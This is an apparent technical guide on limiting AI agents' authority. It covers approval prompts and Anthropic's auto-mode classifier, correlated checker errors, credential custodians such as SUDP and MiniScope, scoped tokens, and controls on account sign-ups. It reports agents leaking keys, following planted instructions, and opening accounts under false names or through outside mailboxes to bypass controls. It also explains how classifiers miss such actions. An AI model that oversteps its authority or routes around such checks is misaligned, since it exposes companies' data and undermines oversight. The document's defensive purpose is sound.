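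Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers blocked the command 143 times (13.6%), while Anthropic's automatic checker, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

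Fatigue explains some of the testers' result. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But even at the start they missed about five out of six, so asking less often wouldn't fully solve the problem.

The experiment has several limits. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where they had no code, customers or keys of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in it could do harm. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands they saw or how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the same sessions. The second number matters because a checker can always catch more dangerous commands by blocking more commands overall. The commands were plainly dangerous, so the experiment tested whether people notice danger, not whether they know if procurement has agreed to a purchase. Anthropic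 also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default in a product it sells. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is large enough that auto mode would very likely still do better in a fairer test of noticing danger, but the exact figures may not apply to people guarding their own systems.

Among real-use sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic's data are weaker evidence because people chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

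Poor approval prompts also contribute to the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and people's files. In 80 of them, the user had switched off the prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites Claude Code data in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupted the agent more often, so they were not simply less careful.

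### How auto mode works

Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a second language model that decides whether each action may go ahead. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the built-in starting mode on every plan in recent versions. Anthropic built it after incidents such as the uploaded GitHub token, and it works as follows:

1. Claude proposes an action. If it only reads a file or edits one inside the project, the software allows it without consulting the classifier.
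2. Other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier's first stage, which answers yes or no without explanation and leans towards blocking.
3. If the first stage objects, a second stage considers the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides.
4. If the second stage also objects, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way rather than work around the block.
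5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software hands over to the user. If no user is present, it stops.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes Claude's own explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and removes tool outputs because attackers plant instructions in them. As a result, the classifier can't tell where a value came from. If the operations agent fetched the database key and emailed it, the classifier would see a request to the vault and later a random-looking string in an email, but not the vault's reply showing that the string was the key.

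By default, auto mode has more than 20 rules about what to block, including searching stored credentials for a usable token, sending internal data outside and sending data to a service the user never specified. In August, Anthropic described a stricter category of *hard denies*, which the classifier should never approve even if the user asks. Sending secrets to an outsider is in this category, so a user who wants to do it must leave auto mode or run the command personally. None of the rules Anthropic describes is about opening accounts. The rule on unspecified services would probably stop some sign-ups, but not one where the manager had named the survey company but had no authority to buy from it.

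Anthropic tested the classifier on its sets of ordinary actions, overeager actions and artificial leaks:

| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is about nine actions, and with a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample of leaks is larger, but many were disguised, and Anthropic ran this test before it announced the hard denies. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review of important systems with auto mode.

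### Looking for authority and giving it

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. When one user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes to a project), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, it relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic calls this "approval-shaped evidence". For the operations agent, such evidence might be a message from the manager to "give the support desk whatever they need", or procurement's approval of a different account last month. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

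A checker such as auto mode checks whether somebody has already authorized an action. If nobody has, it can block the action or refer it to a person, but it can't authorize the action itself, because the company never gave it the power to buy software or share keys. If it wrongly lets a purchase through, the agent is still acting without authority. If a company decided that software may approve survey accounts up to $50 a month, the authority would come from that decision, and the software would only check each account against it.

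An automatic checker can't reliably tell whether an action is authorized if it hasn't been shown the rules. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the checkers of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the user's intended permission. However, 132 of these 143 actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. In one task, the agent was allowed to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't say whose files it meant. A careful person would have had the same difficulty, but might have asked whose files to delete.

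The researchers then added the missing rules to the requests and had the checkers judge the same actions again. The checkers' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and they also blocked fewer permitted actions. Using a stronger model did not reliably help. When each of the three agents repeated all 128 of these tasks with the rules included, none proposed a forbidden action. The tasks come from the benchmark introduced in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) and are deliberately vague, so the first miss rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary work. The rules came from the benchmark's answer key and were complete, which a company's own rules may not be. None of the tasks involved keys or new accounts. Even so, writing down who may approve which actions seems a cheaper improvement than buying a better checker.

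Codex's checker rates an action's authority and its risk separately. In one run, despite written rules, it approved 16 of the 30 forbidden actions it had rated as poorly authorised but only medium in risk. For 15 of the 16, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small. A checker that reasons this way could let the agent buy a $50 plan without procurement's approval.

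### What two checks miss together

A company might add a second check to make up for an unreliable first one. If the two checks miss shares *p* and *q* of bad actions and their errors are independent, together they miss a share *pq*, so two checks that each miss 10% would together miss 1%.

In Anthropic's experiment, the testers missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands and auto mode missed 11.0%. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. These figures imply that both blocked 137 commands and both missed 110 (10.4%), compared with about 100 (9.5%) if their errors were independent. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode caught but only 5% of those it missed, so some commands were apparently hard for both. Adding the testers to auto mode would have reduced its misses from 116 to 110, which hardly justifies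 interrupting people for approval.

When errors are correlated, the joint miss rate is

**pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))**

where ρ, the correlation, is 0 for independent errors and, if the two checks have equal miss rates, 1 when they always miss the same actions. For the testers and auto mode, ρ was only about 0.09. Two AI checkers could easily have a higher one. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, warn that models trained on similar data probably share blind spots and may fall for the same planted instructions. If two checkers each miss 10% and ρ is 0.5, they jointly miss 5.5%, over five times the independent figure. Gekker and colleagues therefore advise against relying on one agent to review another, and prefer human review, limits built into hardware or mathematical proof that the software obeys a rule.

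Human review is preferable only if the reviewer contributes something the classifier doesn't. For example, a procurement officer who knows that the company already pays for a survey tool can catch a redundant purchase that looks fine to anyone reading the agent's log. A tired tester who reads the same command as the classifier usually can't catch such mistakes.

### Asking every time, sometimes or in advance

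Suppose the operations agent takes 500 actions a week. Four of them disclose a credential or open an account, and three of those four are within limits the company has already approved.

| Arrangement | Requests a week | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 500 | People stop reading |
| Ask only about the two classes | 4 | Software must recognise them |
| Ask only outside pre-approved ranges | 1 | A badly drawn range permits mistakes without anyone noticing |

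The first arrangement fails when an agent makes more requests than a person can review. South imagines an analyst who tells an agent to move an advertising budget to where it gets the most clicks, and the agent makes hundreds of changes within seconds. South recommends that the company instead set limits in advance, such as a maximum budget and a list of approved targets, and that the service receiving the changes enforce them.

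*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes choosing between standing and one-off permission according to the stakes. An agent can have standing permission for routine actions that are easy to reverse. For serious actions, it would get access only when needed and only for that task, with human approval where appropriate. The paper recommends making approvers stop and think, perhaps by requiring a reason, but warns that too many such requests cause *alarm fatigue*, in which people stop responding to warnings. Judged by stakes and reversibility, account creation is better suited than credential disclosure to standing permission within set limits, since a company can cancel a monthly plan but can't undo a technician's having seen customer records.

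A range also depends on who sets it and when. A procurement team setting it in advance can compare suppliers and read their terms, while a user in the middle of a task may click "don't ask again" just to stop the prompts. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. Claude Code's auto mode ignores such rules.

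*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives a reason for caution about advance rules. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what they had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided whether to allow each action. A second group decided only on the actions that a model referred to them, which included all seven that overreached. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money.

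| Group | Average requests | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Decided what a model referred | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Set rules first | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The people who set rules mostly put off the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had a person's approval and 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The difference from the first group is statistically reliable, but the difference from the second is not after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan did not establish why the third group approved so much. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

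These rules were much cruder than procurement's range. Participants could allow or forbid spending money but couldn't specify a supplier or a price, so "ask" was a sensible choice for most people. The study is therefore weak evidence against ranges with exact limits set by someone whose job is to set them. It is better evidence that a company shouldn't rely on "ask" for protection when the person answering has no particular reason to refuse.

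### Acting first and asking later

An agent could also go ahead while it waits for approval, and undo the action if the approver refuses. Gekker and colleagues propose this for long tasks that would otherwise keep stopping. They note that designers would have to define which actions are reversible, limit how much it takes to reverse them, and find a way to show the approver a whole chain of tentative steps.

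Letting the agent act first and having a manager review it afterward suits work that stays under the company's control. The operations agent can draft the survey, choose the questions and prepare a customer list in a private folder, and the company can delete it all if the manager objects. This works less well for opening a new account. The company may be able to close the account the next morning at no cost, but the supplier will already have whatever the agent uploaded, and if the agent agreed to a one-year commitment, the company can't end it just because the manager objects. The agent could instead fill in the form and stop before submitting it.

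Acting before getting approval doesn't suit disclosure. If the agent emails a working key at 11 p.m. and the database owner refuses at 8 a.m., the technician has had nine hours to copy customer records. The agent may be able to send a token that doesn't work until the owner activates it, so that the technician has it ready and the owner can still refuse before anything is exposed.

### What an approval request should show

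Most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), and some show only a question such as "Allow this action?" Neither would help the database owner decide about the support desk. A useful request would describe the effect:

| Item | Request to the database owner |
|---|---|
| Effect | Everyone who can read the vendor's support inbox will be able to read our survey settings |
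| Credential | "Survey repair token" (the request does not display the token itself) |
| What it can't do | Read, change or delete customer records, or create other credentials |
| Duration | One hour from approval |
| If we change our minds | We can revoke the token, but the vendor keeps anything it has copied |
| Reason given by the agent | The survey feature is broken, and the manager needs it by Friday |
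| Alternative | Ask the vendor to use a staff account |
| If nobody answers | The agent doesn't send the token |

A request to create an account should instead give the supplier, the total commitment ("$600 over one year" rather than "$50 a month"), the terms, the data the supplier will receive and the address that can be used to recover the account.

The facts in an approval request should come from the systems involved wherever possible. The database can show what the token permits, and the mail system may be able to show who reads an inbox. The request should also include the agent's reason, labeled separately because the agent may be mistaken or repeating an attacker's text. Gekker and colleagues suggest a short summary that the approver can expand for more detail and check against the underlying data.

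A company can test whether its approvers read these requests by adapting Anthropic's experiment. It could occasionally send the database owner a request that they ought to refuse, such as one that gives a stranger permanent access, and make sure that approving it does nothing. If the owner approves it, the company should send fewer requests, write clearer ones or find a different approver.

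## How can the separate authority be enforced?

Suppose the company adds a line to the operations agent's instructions: "Never send a credential to anyone without approval from the person responsible for it." The agent will probably obey most of the time, but it can still read the database key and email it. If the agent takes the manager's "give them whatever they need" as approval, or follows instructions planted in an email, nothing else stops it from sending the key to the support desk.

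South and colleagues conclude that instructions in ordinary language aren't reliable enough to use alone. A phrase such as "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts, and a model may have to choose between conflicting instructions. They propose that a model translate the user's wishes into structured rules, that the user check those rules, and that conventional software enforce them. Noyan makes the case for software enforcement in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, arguing that an agent can't misuse a credential that isn't in its context, however it reasons. Written instructions are still useful because an agent that knows the rule can ask for approval early instead of being blocked later.

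### Checking every operation

Complete mediation means that software checks every operation on a protected resource. The principle dates back at least to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, but agents make it harder to apply because they can reach a resource by so many routes. The operations agent might reach the customer database through its database tool, a script it has written, or a browser already logged in to the administrator's page. A check inside the database tool covers only the first of these routes.

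Zhou and Zhang describe systems that put the check at a lower level. One intercepts the requests a browser sends, and another confines the programs that provide an agent's tools. An agent has fewer ways around a check at that level, but the check has less information. It has to detect that an account is being opened from some form fields and a web address.

The check must also cover the values an agent puts into each call, such as an email's recipient. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audits three popular kinds of toolkit for building agents and finds that, by default, all three control which tools an agent may call but don't authorise these values.

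South recommends separating the program that intercepts a request from the one that decides whether to permit it, so that a security team can change the policy in one place. Neither program helps if the agent can rewrite the policy or reach the database directly. South also warns that agents bypass the controls companies have built into their APIs when they work through a screen instead.

### How a credential custodian works

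A custodian is a service that holds credentials and uses them for the agent. If the operations agent needs to look up the company's survey settings, the process is as follows:

1. The agent requests the operation and refers to the credential by a name, such as "survey database key".
2. The custodian checks that a grant covers this operation, with these details.
3. The custodian adds the real key to the request.
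4. It sends the request to the database.
5. It returns the result to the agent, without the key.

If a custodian holds the key and the agent knows only its name, "survey database key", then the agent can reveal only that name when it emails the support desk. The custodian must also limit which servers can receive each key. Otherwise, the agent could disclose a key by having the custodian send it to a server the agent chose.

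The vendor's replies need as much care as the agent's requests. If the agent asks the vendor to create a new API key, the reply will contain the key. A custodian should store it and give the agent only a name that refers to it.

A custodian protects the key from disclosure but doesn't stop the agent from using it unwisely. If the grant permits deleting customer records, the agent can delete 4,000 of them without seeing the key.

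### SUDP: approval for one exact operation

Yu and colleagues propose a custodian, the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP), that ties each approval to a precise description of an operation. The description includes the action and its target, who may carry it out, who may receive any secret, when the approval expires and how many times it can be used.

The person approving the operation reads this description on their own device and signs it with a passkey, a login key that stays on the device. Slightly simplified, the passkey signs this value:

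**β = H(label ∥ r ∥ H(o))**

Here *o* is the description, *r* is a random value that the custodian issues for this request, and the label marks what the signature is for. The symbol ∥ joins pieces of data. H is a hash function, which turns data into a short fingerprint that changes if the data does. If the agent alters the recipient after the approval, H(*o*) changes, the signature no longer matches and the custodian refuses. The custodian also accepts each *r* only once, so nobody can reuse an approval.

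The same use of the passkey produces the key that decrypts the custodian's store, so a thief who copies only the stored data can't read the secrets in it.

Approvals don't have to be single-use. A person can sign a standing grant that works repeatedly until it expires. Yu and colleagues suggest this for low-risk work such as reading an inbox. One signature can also cover a fixed list of operations.

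SUDP has a separate procedure for approved disclosures. If the database owner agrees to give the technician a repair token, the custodian encrypts it so that only the technician can open it. The agent can deliver the message but can't read the token, and neither can anyone who receives a copy by mistake. The technician can still pass the token on after opening it.

In Yu and colleagues' test, an ordinary call took 0.45 milliseconds on average, and a call through the custodian took 1.21 milliseconds. The extra 0.76 milliseconds is negligible, but the test ran on one machine with software standing in for the passkey device. It also left out the wait for a person to answer, which may take minutes or hours. Yu and colleagues list the overhead of approvals in realistic work as an open problem.

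SUDP provably has six of the seven security properties defined for it, given standard cryptographic assumptions and a correct description of each operation. The seventh, protecting secrets in the custodian's memory during use, needs special hardware. Without that hardware, an attacker who takes over a running custodian can read the secrets it is using. The custodian will also carry out a dangerous operation if the approver signs it, so SUDP doesn't protect against an approver who signs requests without reading them.

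### MiniScope: approval for a group of operations

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, use a coarser check so that the user is asked fewer questions. The agent first submits a plan listing the calls it intends to make. MiniScope works out the smallest set of permissions that would cover the plan and asks the user for any that are missing. The user can allow a permission once, for the session or permanently, or refuse it. The agent then receives a session token. MiniScope intercepts each call, checks it against the permissions attached to that token, and substitutes the user's real credentials before forwarding it.

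MiniScope calculates the smallest set from the OAuth scopes that each service publishes. It chooses scopes to minimise

**Σ cost(v) · x(v)**

where *x(v)* is 1 if it selects scope *v* and 0 otherwise, and the cost depends on how many commands the scope permits. The selected scopes must cover every call in the plan. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always give the best total, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, for example, more than one route can authorise 24 of the 37 commands.

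Which scope is "smallest" still depends on how one compares them. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope's paper doesn't discuss whether its answer is unique. For example, one scope might let an agent read every calendar, while another might let it edit a single calendar. Neither contains the other, so somebody has to judge which is worse to grant.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real applications, using requests written by a language model. MiniScope increased the running time by 1% to 6%. Having a language model choose the permissions was far slower, and the models often chose more permissions than the task needed. The researchers also checked the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services, and found six that requested excessive permissions. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for instance, had access to 50 commands when its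 advertised functions needed 32. The companies may have changed these connectors since the paper appeared in December 2025.

In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope required confirmation for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. That is a lot for a system meant to reduce confirmation prompts, and real users might behave differently.

MiniScope doesn't stop misuse within a permission the user has granted. Permission to send Slack messages, for example, usually covers everyone in the workspace. MiniScope would keep the database key from the operations agent, but an agent with permission to send email could still send the customer list to a stranger. SUDP can also limit an approval to a particular recipient, but this requires more approvals or carefully defined standing grants. A company should probably use something like SUDP for the few operations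 that create keys or send them out, and something like MiniScope for ordinary reading and writing.

### Tokens that are useless to a stranger

Some programs can't work through a custodian and need their own credential. The company can then choose one that is of little use to anyone else who obtains it.

A proof-of-possession token works only with a matching private key, so someone who has only the token can't use it. In the version called DPoP, the agent's software creates a pair of keys, and the authorisation server ties the token to the public one. With every request, the software signs a short statement of the request's address, type and time with the private key. The receiving service checks the signature before it accepts the token.

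Suppose the agent emails a credential to the support desk on Wednesday evening and the technician opens the message on Thursday morning:

| What the agent emailed | What the technician can do with it |
|---|---|
| The company's database key | Anything the key permits, until somebody revokes it |
| A token that can only read survey settings | Read the survey settings, until it expires or somebody revokes it |
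| The same token with a one-hour lifetime | Nothing |
| A proof-of-possession token without its private key | Nothing, even if the token is still valid |

Narrow permissions, short lifetimes and proof of possession each reduce a different factor in the exposure model. They work best together because proof of possession makes a token useless to a stranger but leaves it fully usable by the agent. For this reason, Yu and colleagues object to relying on proof of possession alone. An agent that can read the private key can also disclose it along with the token, so the key should stay in hardware or in a separate program that signs requests without revealing it.

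Even a token with a narrow scope may allow too much. As *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains, a service can't tell a payment the user wanted from any other payment the token allows.

### NIST on shared credentials

In February 2026, NIST published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues. NIST was asking for comments on a possible project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents, according to Biometric Update's *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity, authorization standards*.

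NIST's *Back to the Future*, a later post based partly on those comments, opposes people sharing their logins with agents, saying "Credential sharing is a bad idea in all contexts." Its main objection is the loss of accountability, which matters most in areas such as finance and health. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the user or system that operates it. It recommends short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens that work only at their intended service, and says DPoP can prevent many kinds of token theft.

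By this advice, the operations agent should never log in to the survey tool as the administrator, even if the IT department agrees. It should have its own account there, with permission to send surveys. This would also meet the manager's original request better than any of the agent's three options.

NIST is less confident about consumers. A shop has little control over which agents its customers use, and may be unable to tell a customer from an agent that has the customer's password. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also the easy one. It also warns that agents can ask for passwords through features that let them request more information from their users. The post is advice, and NIST plans further publications, so companies don't yet have a finished standard from it for agents.

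### Controlling what leaves the company

A custodian protects only the credentials it holds. The agent may find others in an old script or a settings file, so the company also needs a check on outgoing data.

The simplest check compares each email, upload and web form with the secrets in the vault and with known key formats. It would catch the database key but could miss a password that isn't in the vault. The company should run the check on its mail server and network gateway as well as in the agent's tools, because a script may send data without using the mail tool or the browser. South describes software that masks personal details before they reach a model. The same technique could remove a key from a log or screenshot before the file is sent to an outside model provider.

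Information-flow tracking follows data instead of trying to recognise it. The software that takes the database key from the vault attaches a label to it, such as "database vendor's API only", and anything made from the key inherits that label. If the agent puts the key into an email, the mail server compares the label with the recipient and refuses to send the email, even if the key looks like a random string. When one agent saved a key in a folder and another shared the folder, the label would have stayed on the file. But Zhou and Zhang stress that this works only if every tool and agent that handles the data preserves the label.

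This is difficult with language models because once a model has read a key along with fifty pages of other material, the software can't easily tell which of the model's later sentences depend on the key. Labelling all of them as dependent would stop the agent from emailing anyone except the database vendor, but labelling none would leave the key unprotected. Zhu and colleagues describe designs that avoid this problem by dividing the agent. In one, a planner works only with trusted data, and a separate executor carries out the plan. Such an agent can send a value to its destination without the planner reading it, but it is less able to change its plan in response to what it finds in a document.

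### Points a company controls in a sign-up

Opening an account doesn't require an existing secret, so a custodian alone can't prevent it. But most sign-ups need something else that the company controls:

| What the sign-up needs | What the company can do | What this control misses |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | Let the agent's address receive mail only from approved senders | Sign-ups with an outside mailbox |
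| Phone number | Send all verification codes to an employee | Services that don't ask for a number |
| Payment card | Use a separate card number, with its own limit, for each approved supplier | Free accounts and suppliers that send invoices |
| Company login | Require an administrator to approve each new service | Accounts with their own passwords |
| Network access | Let the agent reach only approved websites | Agents running outside the company's network |

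The company login here is single sign-on, which lets staff use one identity for many services. South describes SCIM, a related standard for automatically creating and removing accounts as people join and leave. An experimental extension would give each agent its own entry, with a named owner, so the company could remove agents in the same way.

If the company only blocked sign-ups, the agent couldn't open the survey accounts that procurement has already approved. A better arrangement is an internal sign-up service, which alone can use the company's addresses and cards to open accounts. The agent asks it for an account, and it creates a record like this:

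| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of marketing operations, with a named deputy |
| Purpose | Friday's customer survey |
| Supplier and terms | Example Surveys, monthly plan |
| Spending limit | $50 a month and $100 in total |
| Data | Names and email addresses of customers who accept surveys |
| Recovery address | A company mailbox that the owner and deputy can open |
| Closing date | Six weeks after the account opens |

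The service first checks the request against procurement's range and sets aside $100 from the budget. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a similar step, in which software checks the agent against the organisation's record of who may do what, reserves the amount, and then issues a single-use credential. Without the reservation, two agents could each find the same remaining $100 and both spend it.

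The sign-up service should save the record before it contacts the supplier. If the connection fails halfway, the record remains, marked "unconfirmed", and someone can look for a welcome email before trying again. Once the account exists, the service puts the new password and keys into the custodian and gives the agent only their names.

A week before the closing date, the service prompts the owner to decide whether to keep the account. If nobody answers, it downloads the survey results and closes the account. It must also cancel the plan rather than rely on the card declining payment, which would not end the contract.

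### The outside mailbox

An agent that can use an outside email provider can avoid most of these controls. It can open a free mailbox, use that address to join a free service, and read the confirmation message without using the company's mail server, phones, cards or single sign-on. Claude Mythos 5 registered with PyPI in much this way.

Only the network control remains. Blocking known email providers helps a little, but no list of them will be complete. Blocking every website by default and allowing only those the agent needs is safer, but an approved site may offer accounts of its own. For example, an agent may reasonably need to download tools from GitHub, where AISI's test agents opened accounts under false names. The company could let the agent read such sites but not submit forms, although this would also block some harmless searches.

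This makes the agent much less useful for open-ended research. One compromise is to give an agent either open web access or company data and keys, but not both. A research agent with open web access could still open an unwanted free account, but it would have no customer list to upload. The rule also has to cover agents that run on employees' laptops or on a vendor's servers, whose traffic may never pass through the company's network.

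### What the receiving service can check

The survey company could also refuse the sign-up if the agent couldn't prove its authority. South and colleagues propose *authenticated delegation*, which lets an outside service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which user the agent represents and what that user has permitted. The agent presents three tokens. The first identifies the user, and the second describes the agent. The user signs the third, a delegation token, which refers to the other two and states the agent's permissions, along with when they expire or where to check whether the user has revoked them.

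The survey company would check that the signatures are valid, that the three tokens belong together, and that the delegation is current and covers opening an account. If the manager had delegated only "send a survey", the sign-up would fail. But if the manager had signed a delegation to buy software, all three tokens would be valid even though only procurement is allowed to buy it. To catch this, the employer would have to confirm that the manager had the authority to delegate the purchase, for example through the organisational record in *Provable Authority*.

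Few services can make such checks today. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed 30 agents and found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests so that websites could verify the source. Six agents imitated ordinary human browsing, and 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI.

Signing has since spread through a method called Web Bot Auth. According to the security company CHEQ, Shopify announced in May 2026 that it signs its agents' requests, and Google started signing in June. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai among the companies that verify signatures, but still describes the method as niche on the open web. The IETF's working group did not adopt its first draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), until September. In November, *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) still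 called verifiable identity the next problem for a web used by agents.

These signatures prove much less than a delegation token would. The software vendor TinyFish explains that a signature must cover the destination website, the times of creation and expiry, and the signing key, but need not cover the page or the contents of a form. A valid signature might therefore show the survey company that a request came from OpenAI's agent, but not which customer sent the agent or whether that customer had agreed to the terms.

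Payment systems come closer to proving authority. *Provable Authority* describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which ties a user's signed permission to the contents of a particular transaction. That could help with the $50 plan, but a free account involves no payment to authorise.

### Finding and closing what the agent left behind

Suppose the company learns the following Monday that its agent emailed the database key to the support desk and opened a survey account with an outside mailbox. The company should first stop that agent and any others it passed work to. Zhou and Zhang warn that a helper agent can keep working after the first agent has changed its plan, and that an outgoing message can stay queued after its approval has ended.

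The company then needs a list of every credential the agent could read, since the logs may not show everything it sent. It should start by revoking those that can create other credentials, along with any keys created with them. As Yu and colleagues point out, the service that accepts the old key has to stop accepting it. Changing the vault's encryption doesn't help with a key that has already left. The company can try the old key to confirm that it fails.

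A custodian makes keys much easier to replace, because programs that know a key only by name go on working when the custodian replaces it. Access is more complicated to withdraw when several people have granted it. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that records each grant as a link in a network. When someone withdraws a link, the agent keeps its access only if another valid chain of grants still supports it.

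Unneeded authority should be removed routinely, without waiting for an incident. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each action correctly from ending that authority once it is no longer needed. MiniScope automatically discards a session's permissions when the session ends, but anything the user has marked "Always allow" remains until the user removes it.

To find unknown accounts, the company can search its mail for welcome messages and receipts, and check card statements and single sign-on records. These searches will miss the account with the outside mailbox, which the company can find only through the agent's own log or a network record of the sites the agent visited. South recommends logs that identify both the agent and the person it was working for, so the company would also know whom to ask about the account.

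The company should save the survey results and any evidence it needs, cancel the plan, revoke the account's keys, ask the supplier to delete the customer list, and close the account, in that order. It should close the mailbox last, since the supplier will send its confirmation there. Ideally, it should keep the mailbox open for another billing cycle, because an invoice may be the first sign that the account is still open.
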